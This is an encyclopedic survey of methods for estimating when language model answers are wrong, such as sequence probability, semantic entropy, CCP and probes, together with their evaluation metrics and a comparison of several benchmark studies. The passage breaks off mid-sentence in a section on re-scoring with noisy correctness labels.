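# Empirical comparisons of uncertainty quantification methods for language models

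## What uncertainty scores are and how they are compared

Uncertainty quantification methods for language models estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. Each method gives the answer an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when an error is more likely. These scores are useful because language models write just as fluently when their answers are wrong as when they are right. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6. The correct digit is 5, but nothing in the answer showed that it was wrong. A system with a good uncertainty score could decline to answer in such a case, pass the question to a person, or look up the answer first.

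Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues tested 46 of them in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Some scores use the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Others come from comparing several answers to the same question, asking the model to grade itself, or taking measurements inside the network.

### Where the probabilities come from

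A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it and repeats until the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

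These probabilities should be related to errors because training raises the probability of continuations that fit the training text. If thousands of documents agree on the capital of France, one continuation ends up with nearly all the probability. Where the training text was sparse or contradictory, the probability tends to spread over several candidates, and whichever one the model outputs is more likely to be wrong.

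How a model spreads its probability is only loosely linked to what it knows, though. A model whose training data repeated the same falsehood will give that falsehood a high probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) acknowledges this limit. Probability can also spread for reasons unrelated to ignorance. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) mentions the question of when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl (as of 2023). Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible answers, because the game was in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. Researchers call this kind of spread aleatoric uncertainty, and they call spread that comes from missing knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Most scores measure a mixture of the two.

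### Scores from a single answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This is the sequence probability, or MSP (for maximum sequence probability). Researchers turn it into an uncertainty score by taking either 1 − P(y | x) or −log P(y | x), which rank answers in the same order. Aichberger and colleagues call the logarithmic form G-NLL when the answer comes from greedy decoding. The score takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the token probabilities while generating the answer.

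Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers come out as less certain than short ones. Perplexity removes that direct effect by averaging over the L tokens of the answer:

perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × log P(y | x))

Sequence probability and perplexity can rank answers differently. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.68 and a perplexity of 1.13. A twenty-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a sequence probability of only 0.36, but a perplexity of 1.05. The short answer looks safer by sequence probability, and the long one looks safer by perplexity. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that correcting for length, as perplexity does, assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length. That is sometimes roughly true, but it may well be false on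 a trivia test with short reference answers, where a long answer is often a bad sign in itself.

Both scores use only the probability of the token that the system picked, whereas token entropy uses the whole distribution. At each position it sums −p × log p over the vocabulary, and the mean over positions is the score for the answer. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 3.0 if a hundred other tokens have 0.005 each. The sequence probability is the same in both cases.

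All of these scores count doubt about wording along with doubt about facts. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to filter out the part that does not matter. It relies on a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. LM-Polygraph is the software library behind the benchmark of Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, and it computes CCP as follows. At each position it takes the model's most probable tokens, puts each one in place of the original, and has the NLI model compare the results. Then:

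CCP = (probability of the tokens that entail the original) ÷ (probability of those that entail or contradict it)

Suppose a model writing a biography follows "was born in" with "1934", which had a probability of 0.5, while "1935" had 0.2 and "Paris" had 0.3. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) counts "1935" because it contradicts the claim, but leaves out "Paris" because it would have started a different claim, about a place. The CCP for this token is therefore 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the product of the CCP values for all tokens. The product can be taken over any stretch of tokens, so the method also works on a single claim inside a long text.

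Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) keeps every token but gives them unequal weights. Its token-level version, TokenSAR, deletes each token in turn and uses a similarity model to measure how much the meaning of the text changes. Tokens that change the meaning more get larger weights, so filler words count for little. The score is the weighted average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. Full SAR also samples more answers. It raises each sampled answer's probability according to how similar the other answers are to it and how probable they are, then averages the negative logarithms of the raised probabilities.

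### Scores from several answers

A natural measure of overall uncertainty is the entropy of the distribution over all possible answers, but it can't feasibly be computed exactly because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) instead estimated the entropy from samples, for machine translation and speech recognition. The simplest estimate is the average negative log-probability of K answers sampled from the model, with each answer's value optionally divided by its length.

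Kuhn and colleagues saw a flaw in applying this to questions and answers. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different sequences, so a model that wavers between them has high entropy, and yet it is in no doubt about the capital. Their remedy is semantic entropy, which has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, according to an NLI model that reads them together with the question.
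3. Add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over the groups.

The paper gives an example in which the answers to "What is the capital of France?" are "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Each answer means something different, so the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the ordinary entropy stays at 0.94, but the first two answers merge into one group with a probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. The grouping step can fail, so the researchers checked it by hand on 300 generated answers. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

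Semantic entropy has more than one formula. Kuhn and colleagues average the negative log-probability over the groups of samples, weighting each group equally, while LM-Polygraph weights each group by its share of the samples. Xia and colleagues describe discrete semantic entropy, which uses only the frequency of each group and so needs no token probabilities.

Lin and colleagues gave up token probabilities altogether, with commercial models in mind that return only text. Their procedure samples m answers and fills an m-by-m table with the similarity of each pair, from 0 to 1. The similarity can be the share of words that two answers have in common, or the probability of entailment from an NLI model, averaged over both directions. Three uncertainty scores come out of this table:

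- DegMat (from "degree matrix") is 1 minus the average of all entries, so it measures how far the answers differ on average.
- EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers have. It treats the table as a network of linked answers, computes the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalized Laplacian matrix, and sums 1 − λ over those below 1.
- Eccentricity uses eigenvectors of the same matrix as coordinates. Each answer becomes a point, and the score grows with the distance of the points from their common centre.

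If two answers are "Paris" and one is "London", and similarity is idealized as 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones, five of the nine entries in the table are ones. DegMat is then 1 − 5/9, or about 0.44. The eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1, so EigV is 2, the number of distinct meanings. Real similarities fall between 0 and 1, so EigV gives a fractional count.

Semantic entropy and EigV give one value per question, whichever of the sampled answers the user sees. The table can also be used to score each answer by its average similarity to the whole sample, which in the example is 2/3 for either "Paris" and 1/3 for "London". Much of the literature uses "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, but Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" only for the question and "confidence" only for a single answer, and they object to the common practice of using one to predict the other. Agnimo and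 colleagues instead take the uncertainty of the question as the target and treat any score of a single answer as a proxy for it.

Consistency methods compare a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, so they all depend on random sampling. With greedy decoding, every answer would be identical.

### Self-assessment, density scores and probes

Another approach is to ask the model about its own answer. For P(True), researchers show the model the question and its answer in a second prompt and ask whether the answer is true. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the token "True". If token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can repeat the prompt and count how often the model outputs "True". Verbalized confidence is a simpler method in which researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase such as "very likely". They can ask in the original prompt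 or in a follow-up, and in some versions they ask for several guesses with a confidence for each.

The remaining methods use the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute on the way to each token. Density methods measure how unfamiliar these are. The usual one, the Mahalanobis distance, starts from a set of reference texts and records the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their activations. For a new text with activations h, the score is

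(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

which is the squared distance from the mean, adjusted for how much the reference texts vary in each direction. A relative version subtracts the same distance computed for a large general-purpose collection, so that a text does not score high merely for being odd in general.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability, using weights learned from answers already labeled correct or incorrect. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to separate the effects of the design choices. These choices include which layer to read, whether to use its hidden states or the attention weights (which record how strongly the model drew on each earlier token), whether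 to take the last token or an average over the answer, and who or what labels the answers.

An uncertainty score can be used only where its inputs are available. White-box methods need token probabilities or activations, while black-box methods need only the generated text. Supervised methods, unlike unsupervised ones, need answers labelled right or wrong. Density methods don't fit neatly into either group because they need texts for fitting but no labels.

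| Score | Access to the model | Extra work per question | Data for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity, token entropy | Token probabilities | None | None |
| CCP | Token probabilities, including unchosen tokens | NLI model | None |
| TokenSAR | Token probabilities | Similarity model | None |
| SAR | Token probabilities | Several more answers, similarity model | None |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities (text alone for the discrete variant) | Several more answers, NLI model | None |
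| DegMat, EigV, Eccentricity | Text alone | Several more answers, NLI model or word overlap | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities (text alone if repeated) | One more prompt, or several | None |
| Verbalized confidence | Text alone | None, or one more prompt | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | None | Reference texts, unlabelled |
| Probe | Activations | None | Answers labelled right or wrong |

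### Measuring whether a score works

Testing an uncertainty score produces two numbers for each answer, the uncertainty score and a grade for the answer's quality. The most common summary of these numbers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every wrong answer above every right one give 1.

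For example, suppose a model gives five answers that, sorted from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The last answer has a higher uncertainty score than all three right ones. The third has a higher score than the first two but a lower score than the fourth. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

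AUROC requires each output to be marked right or wrong. Translations and summaries are usually better or worse by degrees, and for such graded marks many studies use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how average quality changes as the most uncertain outputs are removed. *LM-Polygraph* uses it, and *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, describes the computation. It removes the most uncertain outputs in steps and averages the quality of the remaining outputs at each step. It then compares the result with random removal and with an ideal score (the "oracle"), which always removes the worst output first.

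| Answers kept | Share right, actual order | Share right, ideal order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.870 |

Random removal leaves the share of right answers at 0.6 on average, however many go. PRR is the part of the possible gain that the score achieved:

PRR = (0.803 − 0.6) ÷ (0.870 − 0.6) ≈ 0.75

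A PRR of 1 means that the score ranks answers in the ideal order, 0 means that it does no better than chance, and a negative value means that rejecting answers by the score tends to remove the better ones. Some studies, including that of Lin and colleagues, instead report the unscaled average (here 0.803), called the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC).

PRR has no single definition. In the version that Malinin and Gales describe, a person replaces rejected answers with correct ones instead of discarding them, and the curve tracks the errors that remain. This version gives 0.67 on the same five answers. When answers are marked only right or wrong, it always equals 2 × AUROC − 1. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of language-model agents that pass difficult decisions to a larger model, stops the curve at 50% rejection, on the grounds that discarding more artificially inflates the quality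 figures. A similar cutoff, averaging over only the first three rows of the table, gives a PRR of 0.39. The same ordering of five answers can therefore score 0.75, 0.67 or 0.39, so PRRs from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm changes neither. Calibration is a different property, and it applies to scores meant to be read as probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the condition that answers with a confidence of c have an expected correctness of c, so seven in ten answers with a confidence of 70% should be right.

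The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and states 99% confidence for each right answer and 95% for each wrong one, every wrong answer ranks below every right one and AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 97.4% and the accuracy is 60%, so with all ten answers in one bin from 90% to 100%, ECE is 0.37. Conversely, a model that states 60% for all ten has an ECE of zero, but its scores can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

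Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor ranking. Given some graded answers, a curve that converts raw scores into observed success rates can fix calibration without changing the order of the scores. Vashurin and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses direction. Such a curve cannot correct a bad ranking, which is one reason most comparisons report AUROC or PRR and treat calibration separately, if at all. Another reason is that many scores are not probabilities. Lin and colleagues note that an eccentricity-based confidence could be 10 or 0.4, and neither number is meaningful until it is calibrated.

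### The standard experiment

In most comparisons, researchers have a model answer a dataset of questions with reference answers, and they compute each uncertainty score. A correctness function (a rule or another model) then marks each answer against its reference, and a metric such as AUROC or PRR measures how well the scores predict the marks.

Comparisons often use the same datasets. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, which models usually have to answer from memory, while CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage the model can read. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems. Datasets for longer outputs include XSum, for news summaries, and the WMT translation sets. Vashurin and colleagues test on at most 2,000 items per dataset, or 100 per subject for MMLU, and set aside 1,000 training items for the methods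 that need fitting. Their prompts include five examples for TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k, and none for summaries and translations.

Some correctness functions compare an answer's wording with the reference, either by exact match or by ROUGE-L, which counts overlapping words in order. Others are trained models such as AlignScore, which estimates how far one text supports another. Some studies instead use a general language model to grade the answers. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate each answer from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.7 as correct. When they checked these judgments by hand, about 95% were accurate. All of these functions make errors, and the errors can change which uncertainty score ranks first.

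The choice of which answer to mark also matters. Many studies mark one answer per question, often the greedily decoded one, and use further samples only to compute the consistency scores. Lin and colleagues instead marked all 20 sampled answers. For one of their datasets, Agnimo and colleagues used answers that people had already annotated. Because the token probabilities were missing, they ran each answer back through the model that had written it to compute them.

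Supervised methods also require a choice of training data. Stacey and colleagues train probes on the same amount of data in five settings, ranging from questions from the same dataset as the test questions to a single dataset from a different task. A difference between the data used to train a method and the data it is applied to is called distribution shift.

White-box scores also limit which models researchers can test, because computing them requires access to probabilities or activations. Vashurin and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, Agnimo and colleagues used Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, and Stacey and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. These are small open models, much less capable than the commercial systems most people use in late 2026. A ranking of scores on one of them may not hold on another model.

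## Broad benchmarks: many methods on many tasks

A benchmark suite computes many uncertainty scores on the same answers, so no score benefits from easier questions or a better prompt. Vashurin and colleagues built LM-Polygraph, a suite covering 29 methods, because earlier papers had each tested a few methods under their own conditions and had often left out simple baselines such as sequence probability. For the white-box tests, they used the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, without instruction training. They used four question-answering datasets (CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k), one dataset of news summaries (XSum) and two of translations into English (from French and German). In separate tests, they treated chat models as black boxes and scored individual claims in biographies in English, Arabic, Russian and Chinese.

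### A near-tie in question answering

These are the mean PRRs of nine scores in the white-box tests:

| Score | Questions, Stable LM | Questions, Mistral | Translation and summaries, Stable LM | Translation and summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SAR | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
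| Lexical similarity | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| DegMat | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Lexical similarity is the average word overlap between pairs of sampled answers. HUQ-MD (hybrid uncertainty quantification) merges two rankings of the answers, one from token probabilities and one from the Mahalanobis distance.

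The first five scores in the table do best on question answering, with averages over the two models within 0.02 of each other. They differ much more in the computation they add, from none for sequence probability to generating several more answers per question for SAR and lexical similarity. This average alone gives little reason to use anything beyond sequence probability.

But the average depends heavily on which datasets it includes. MMLU answers are choices among a few fixed options, so sampling more of them adds little. On Stable LM, sequence probability beats DegMat on MMLU by 0.52 to 0.35, while DegMat wins on TriviaQA by 0.63 to 0.56. Without MMLU, SAR and lexical similarity tie for the highest average at 0.47, and sequence probability drops from joint first to 0.44, level with DegMat.

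HUQ-MD's high rank is weak evidence for density methods. On TriviaQA and MMLU its PRR equals that of plain perplexity for both models, and on CoQA it is within 0.01. It beats perplexity clearly only on GSM8k (0.50 against 0.43 for Stable LM, 0.48 against 0.31 for Mistral), which is also the only question set where the Mahalanobis distance is useful on its own. On the other three, the Mahalanobis distance has a PRR between −0.14 and −0.02. Density methods are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but here the reference texts came from the same datasets as the test questions, and a model can still get a typical question wrong.

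P(True) was usually no better than random rejection. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that their models were too small for it, because the earlier experiments in which P(True) beat sequence probability used models with 70 billion parameters or more. P(True) works by asking the model a question, so the lack of instruction training may also have hurt it.

### Translation and summaries

On the longer outputs, SAR, DegMat and semantic entropy, which all compare several samples, perform best, and sequence probability performs much worse. This change in ranking is partly associated with answer length, but it also depends on how the researchers graded the outputs.

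They graded translations with both COMET, a model trained to rate translation quality, and AlignScore, which estimates whether one text supports another. For Stable LM's translations from German, sequence probability has a higher PRR than DegMat under COMET (0.50 versus 0.41) but a lower one under AlignScore (0.11 versus 0.31). DegMat's similarity table comes from an entailment model, which also estimates whether one text supports another, so DegMat and AlignScore may share some of their mistakes.

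The summarization results are even less reliable. The summaries' average AlignScore, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral. By that measure nearly all of them were bad, so any uncertainty score had few good summaries to separate from bad ones. Yet these results count as much as the others in the average.

### Turning scores into readable confidences

Vashurin and colleagues compared four ways of converting raw scores into a confidence between 0 and 1 that users can read, fitting them on the held-out training items. Linear scaling rescales the observed range of scores to fit the interval. Quantile scaling gives the share of held-out answers that had a higher uncertainty. Neither method takes into account whether the answers were good.

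The two other methods do. The binned version sorts the held-out answers into bins by uncertainty and uses the average quality in each bin as the confidence for new answers in that bin. The isotonic version fits a curve from uncertainty to quality that never rises as uncertainty increases. Suppose four held-out answers have uncertainties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and qualities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Quality rises between the second and third answers, so the method pools those two into one point with an uncertainty of 2.5 and a quality of 0.5. It then joins the points with straight lines. A new answer with an uncertainty of 2 gets a confidence of 0.67, and one with an uncertainty of 3 gets 0.33.

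For almost every score, both quality-based methods gave confidences closer to the measured quality than linear or quantile scaling did. Isotonic conversion usually had little effect on the ranking, changing PRR by at most 0.001 for 22 of the 23 scores and lowering it by 0.031 for the other. Binning sometimes changed the ranking much more. It lowered PRR by 0.375 for a simple count of distinct meanings, because all answers in a bin get the same confidence and the bins' confidences need not follow the order of the scores. It raised PRR by 0.784 for P(True), presumably because P(True) had ranked the answers largely backwards and binning gave higher confidence to answers with higher uncertainty.

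The resulting confidence is an estimate of the grader's score. If the grader is AlignScore, a confidence of 0.7 means an expected AlignScore of 0.7, which is not quite the same as a 70% chance that the answer is correct.

### A different winner on newer small models

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods on Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model accessed through its API. Their tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8k and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic tests. Of their seven metrics, three measured ranking, three measured calibration, and one measured the error rate among the answers kept.

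For 16 of the methods they compiled an overall ranking in the setting where the model answers at once, without writing out any reasoning. It averages all seven metrics over the four small models. DegMat and EigV came first and sequence probability second. Behind them came verbalized confidence, P(True) and BSDetector, a method that combines self-assessment with agreement between samples. Ou and colleagues conclude that DegMat and EigV consistently outperform the rest, but their own AUROCs on TriviaQA are less uniform than that:

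| Model | Sequence probability | DegMat | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

On the larger Qwen model, P(True) is the best of all 16 methods and sequence probability clearly beats DegMat. On the Llama models, P(True) is close to guessing and DegMat is far ahead. DegMat wins the average because its lead on Llama is more than twice its deficit on Qwen3 4B.

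The other two datasets provide less evidence than their equal weight suggests. Small models get almost all GSM8k problems wrong when they must answer without written working. For Qwen3 1.7B, average accuracy stays near 2% under most of the scores, however many answers are rejected. HumanEval is so small that the AUROCs have margins of error of about four or five points. There, Qwen3 1.7B has an AUROC of 0.56 for sequence probability and 0.55 for DegMat, a difference well within the margin of error.

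The choice of metrics also matters. Two of the seven are nearly redundant, since one averages the accuracy of the answers kept and the other averages their error rate. A score can do well on the three calibration metrics even if it does not rank correct answers above wrong ones. On GSM8k with Qwen3 4B, eccentricity has by far the lowest ECE (0.08, against 0.49 for sequence probability) but an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Almost every answer was wrong, so assigning low confidence to all of them produced good calibration.

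### Marking for hallucination

Agnimo and colleagues changed what the scores are tested against instead of changing the models. They computed 46 scores with the LM-Polygraph software and tested how well the scores detect hallucination, which they define as a lack of support in the evidence that the model should have relied on. A true statement can therefore count as hallucinated, for example when a summary adds a fact missing from its source.

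Their four tasks were:

- RAGTruth, where the model works from a supplied text and human annotators marked unsupported passages.
- PreciseWikiQA, which has short questions drawn from Wikipedia, to be answered from memory.
- LongWiki, which asks for long answers. A judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and an answer passes if it has enough supported claims and not too many unsupported ones.
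- NonExistentRefusal, which asks about invented things. The model fails if it plays along.

RAGTruth dictated the choice of models. Its human annotations cover the outputs of only six models, and three of those were small and open: Mistral 7B and the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. With four tasks and three models there were 12 dataset-model pairs. The following AUROCs are averages over the three models:

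| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DegMat | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
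| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

AttentionScore comes from the model's attention weights. The DegMat row uses entailment to measure similarity. A version that uses contradiction does better on LongWiki (0.65) and worse on PreciseWikiQA (0.69).

Short factual questions are the only task where most kinds of score work reasonably well. Performance can drop sharply on other tasks. On Mistral 7B, DegMat has an AUROC of 0.80 on PreciseWikiQA but 0.29 on RAGTruth, where hallucinated outputs usually received lower uncertainty scores than sound ones. A method chosen for its results on trivia can therefore do worse than chance on summaries of supplied documents.

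Counting an output's tokens predicts hallucination surprisingly well. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, the count reached 0.75 and beat all 46 scores. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of that model's outputs and 85% of the longest fifth. Among outputs of similar length, the count was close to useless, as expected, but so were sequence probability and CCP on both Llama models. On Mistral, those two scores stayed informative at every length (0.64 to 0.75).

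Agnimo and colleagues judge CCP and CocoaMSP the best compromise between high average performance and consistency. CocoaMSP adjusts sequence probability by how much the answer differs from other sampled answers. These two scores and sequence probability itself rank the answers similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.78, although they are constructed quite differently and require quite different amounts of computation. The density methods did worst again. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 pairs.

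The models failed most of these tests. Llama 2 7B responded as if 1,928 of the 2,000 invented things were real, so its AUROC on that task depends on just 72 refusals. A current model would fail less often and probably on different questions.

### One plain score against one combination

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) is a much narrower study. It tested four methods on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B: verbalized confidence, sequence probability, agreement between sampled answers, and CoCoA. CoCoA multiplies the answer's negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to ten other samples, so the uncertainty is high only if the answer is both improbable and unlike the others. The study used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, GSM8k and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and 310 from SQuAD (questions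 about a passage).

| Dataset | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, sequence probability | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.673 | 0.687 | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| SQuAD | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.062 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.167 |
| GSM8k | 0.838 | 0.786 | 0.104 | 0.081 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues call CoCoA the most reliable method overall, but its ten extra samples barely helped with ranking. CoCoA's two leads are about 0.01, too small to mean much with a few hundred questions, and it loses on GSM8k by 0.05. The case for CoCoA therefore depends on calibration, where it has the lower ECE on three of the four datasets. That evidence is also weak, because the researchers converted both scores to confidences by rescaling them based on the range seen in the test set, without using any graded answers. An isotonic conversion might close the gap in ECE.

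Verbalized confidence performed poorly when the model answered each question only once. On GSM8K, its verbalized confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65% and the AUROC was 0.55. Sampling five answers and weighting their verbalized confidences by agreement raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.78.

In the same experiment, keeping only the TriviaQA answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61% to 87% but discarded almost half of the answers.

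### The four suites side by side

| Suite | Methods | Models | Tasks | Main measure | Overall leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashurin and colleagues, white-box tests | 29 in the whole suite | Mistral 7B, Stable LM 2 12B (base) | Four question sets, one summary set, two translation sets | PRR | Questions: CCP, sequence probability, HUQ-MD, SAR, lexical similarity. Longer outputs: SAR, DegMat, semantic entropy |
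| Ou and colleagues | 21 | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, DeepSeek-V3 | Trivia, mathematics, code | Average rank on seven metrics | DegMat, EigV, then sequence probability |
| Agnimo and colleagues | 46 | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and 13B (chat) | Four hallucination tasks | AUROC | CCP, CocoaMSP |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | 4 | Llama 3.2 3B (instruction-tuned) | Four question sets | AUROC and ECE | CoCoA for calibration, sequence probability level with it for ranking |

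Sequence probability finishes at or near the top in every suite, at least for short answers, and no more elaborate method does so. Density methods fail in both suites that tested them. Self-assessment is poor on most of the small models, though Qwen3 4B is a striking exception. The suites' results are not fully independent, because three of the four groups used the LM-Polygraph software, and an error in its implementation of a method would affect all three.

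The benchmarks disagree partly because they use different tasks. Token probabilities do better in suites with many multiple-choice questions, while comparing samples does better in suites with summaries. The benchmarks also use different baselines. Agnimo and colleagues included answer length, and their view of the field is the most pessimistic partly because this simple measure did about as well as the best scores on two tasks.

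A conflict over sequence probability is harder to explain. Ou and colleagues and Hobelsberger and colleagues both tested Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, but sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.60 in the first study and 0.84 in the second. Comparing samples worked about equally well in both, with an AUROC of 0.84 for DegMat in the first and 0.79 for average agreement in the second. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, and their prompts and marking differed.

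In the first study, sequence probability has an ECE of 0.518 and an identical Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness. The two match when nearly all confidences are close to zero, because both then equal the share of right answers. A trivia answer of a few words seldom has a probability that low, so the model probably wrote much longer outputs, whose probability depended mostly on the extra text. If so, DegMat's large lead on the Llama models, and therefore its first place in the suite, is due in good part to how the models were prompted.

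Suites are good at exposing methods that fail nearly everywhere, and at showing whether a new score beats those that need little compute under equal conditions. They don't explain differences between models well, because the models differ in several ways at once. Qwen3 4B and Llama 2 13B, for example, differ in size, age, training data and tuning. The models are also mostly old, and those in the white-box tests had at most 13 billion parameters. Ou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 only through its API, and Vashurin and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a black box. Both models date from 2024, and none of the four suites includes a leading model of 2026.

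## Re-scoring studies: how far rankings depend on the marking

When two benchmarks rank the same methods differently, the cause may be how the answers were marked. Re-scoring studies test this by keeping the answers and uncertainty scores fixed, marking the answers again with another correctness function, and checking whether the ranking changes.

Marking matters this much because nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, as *Position* (2026), a critique of the field, points out, so researchers test whether uncertainty scores predict correctness. Papers define correctness differently, yet researchers still compare their results as if they were alike, according to the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026). Even with the same judge, a question can count as right or wrong depending on which answers are marked. Some researchers mark the greedy answer, while others give each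 question the majority mark of its 20 sampled answers, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes.

### Random errors shrink every lead

Suppose a correctness function gives the wrong mark with probability p, whatever the answer says. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out what this does to AUROC, which compares pairs of one answer marked wrong and one marked right. If right and wrong answers are equally common, there are three cases:

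- Both marks are correct, with probability (1 − p)². The score orders these pairs properly with probability A, the true AUROC.
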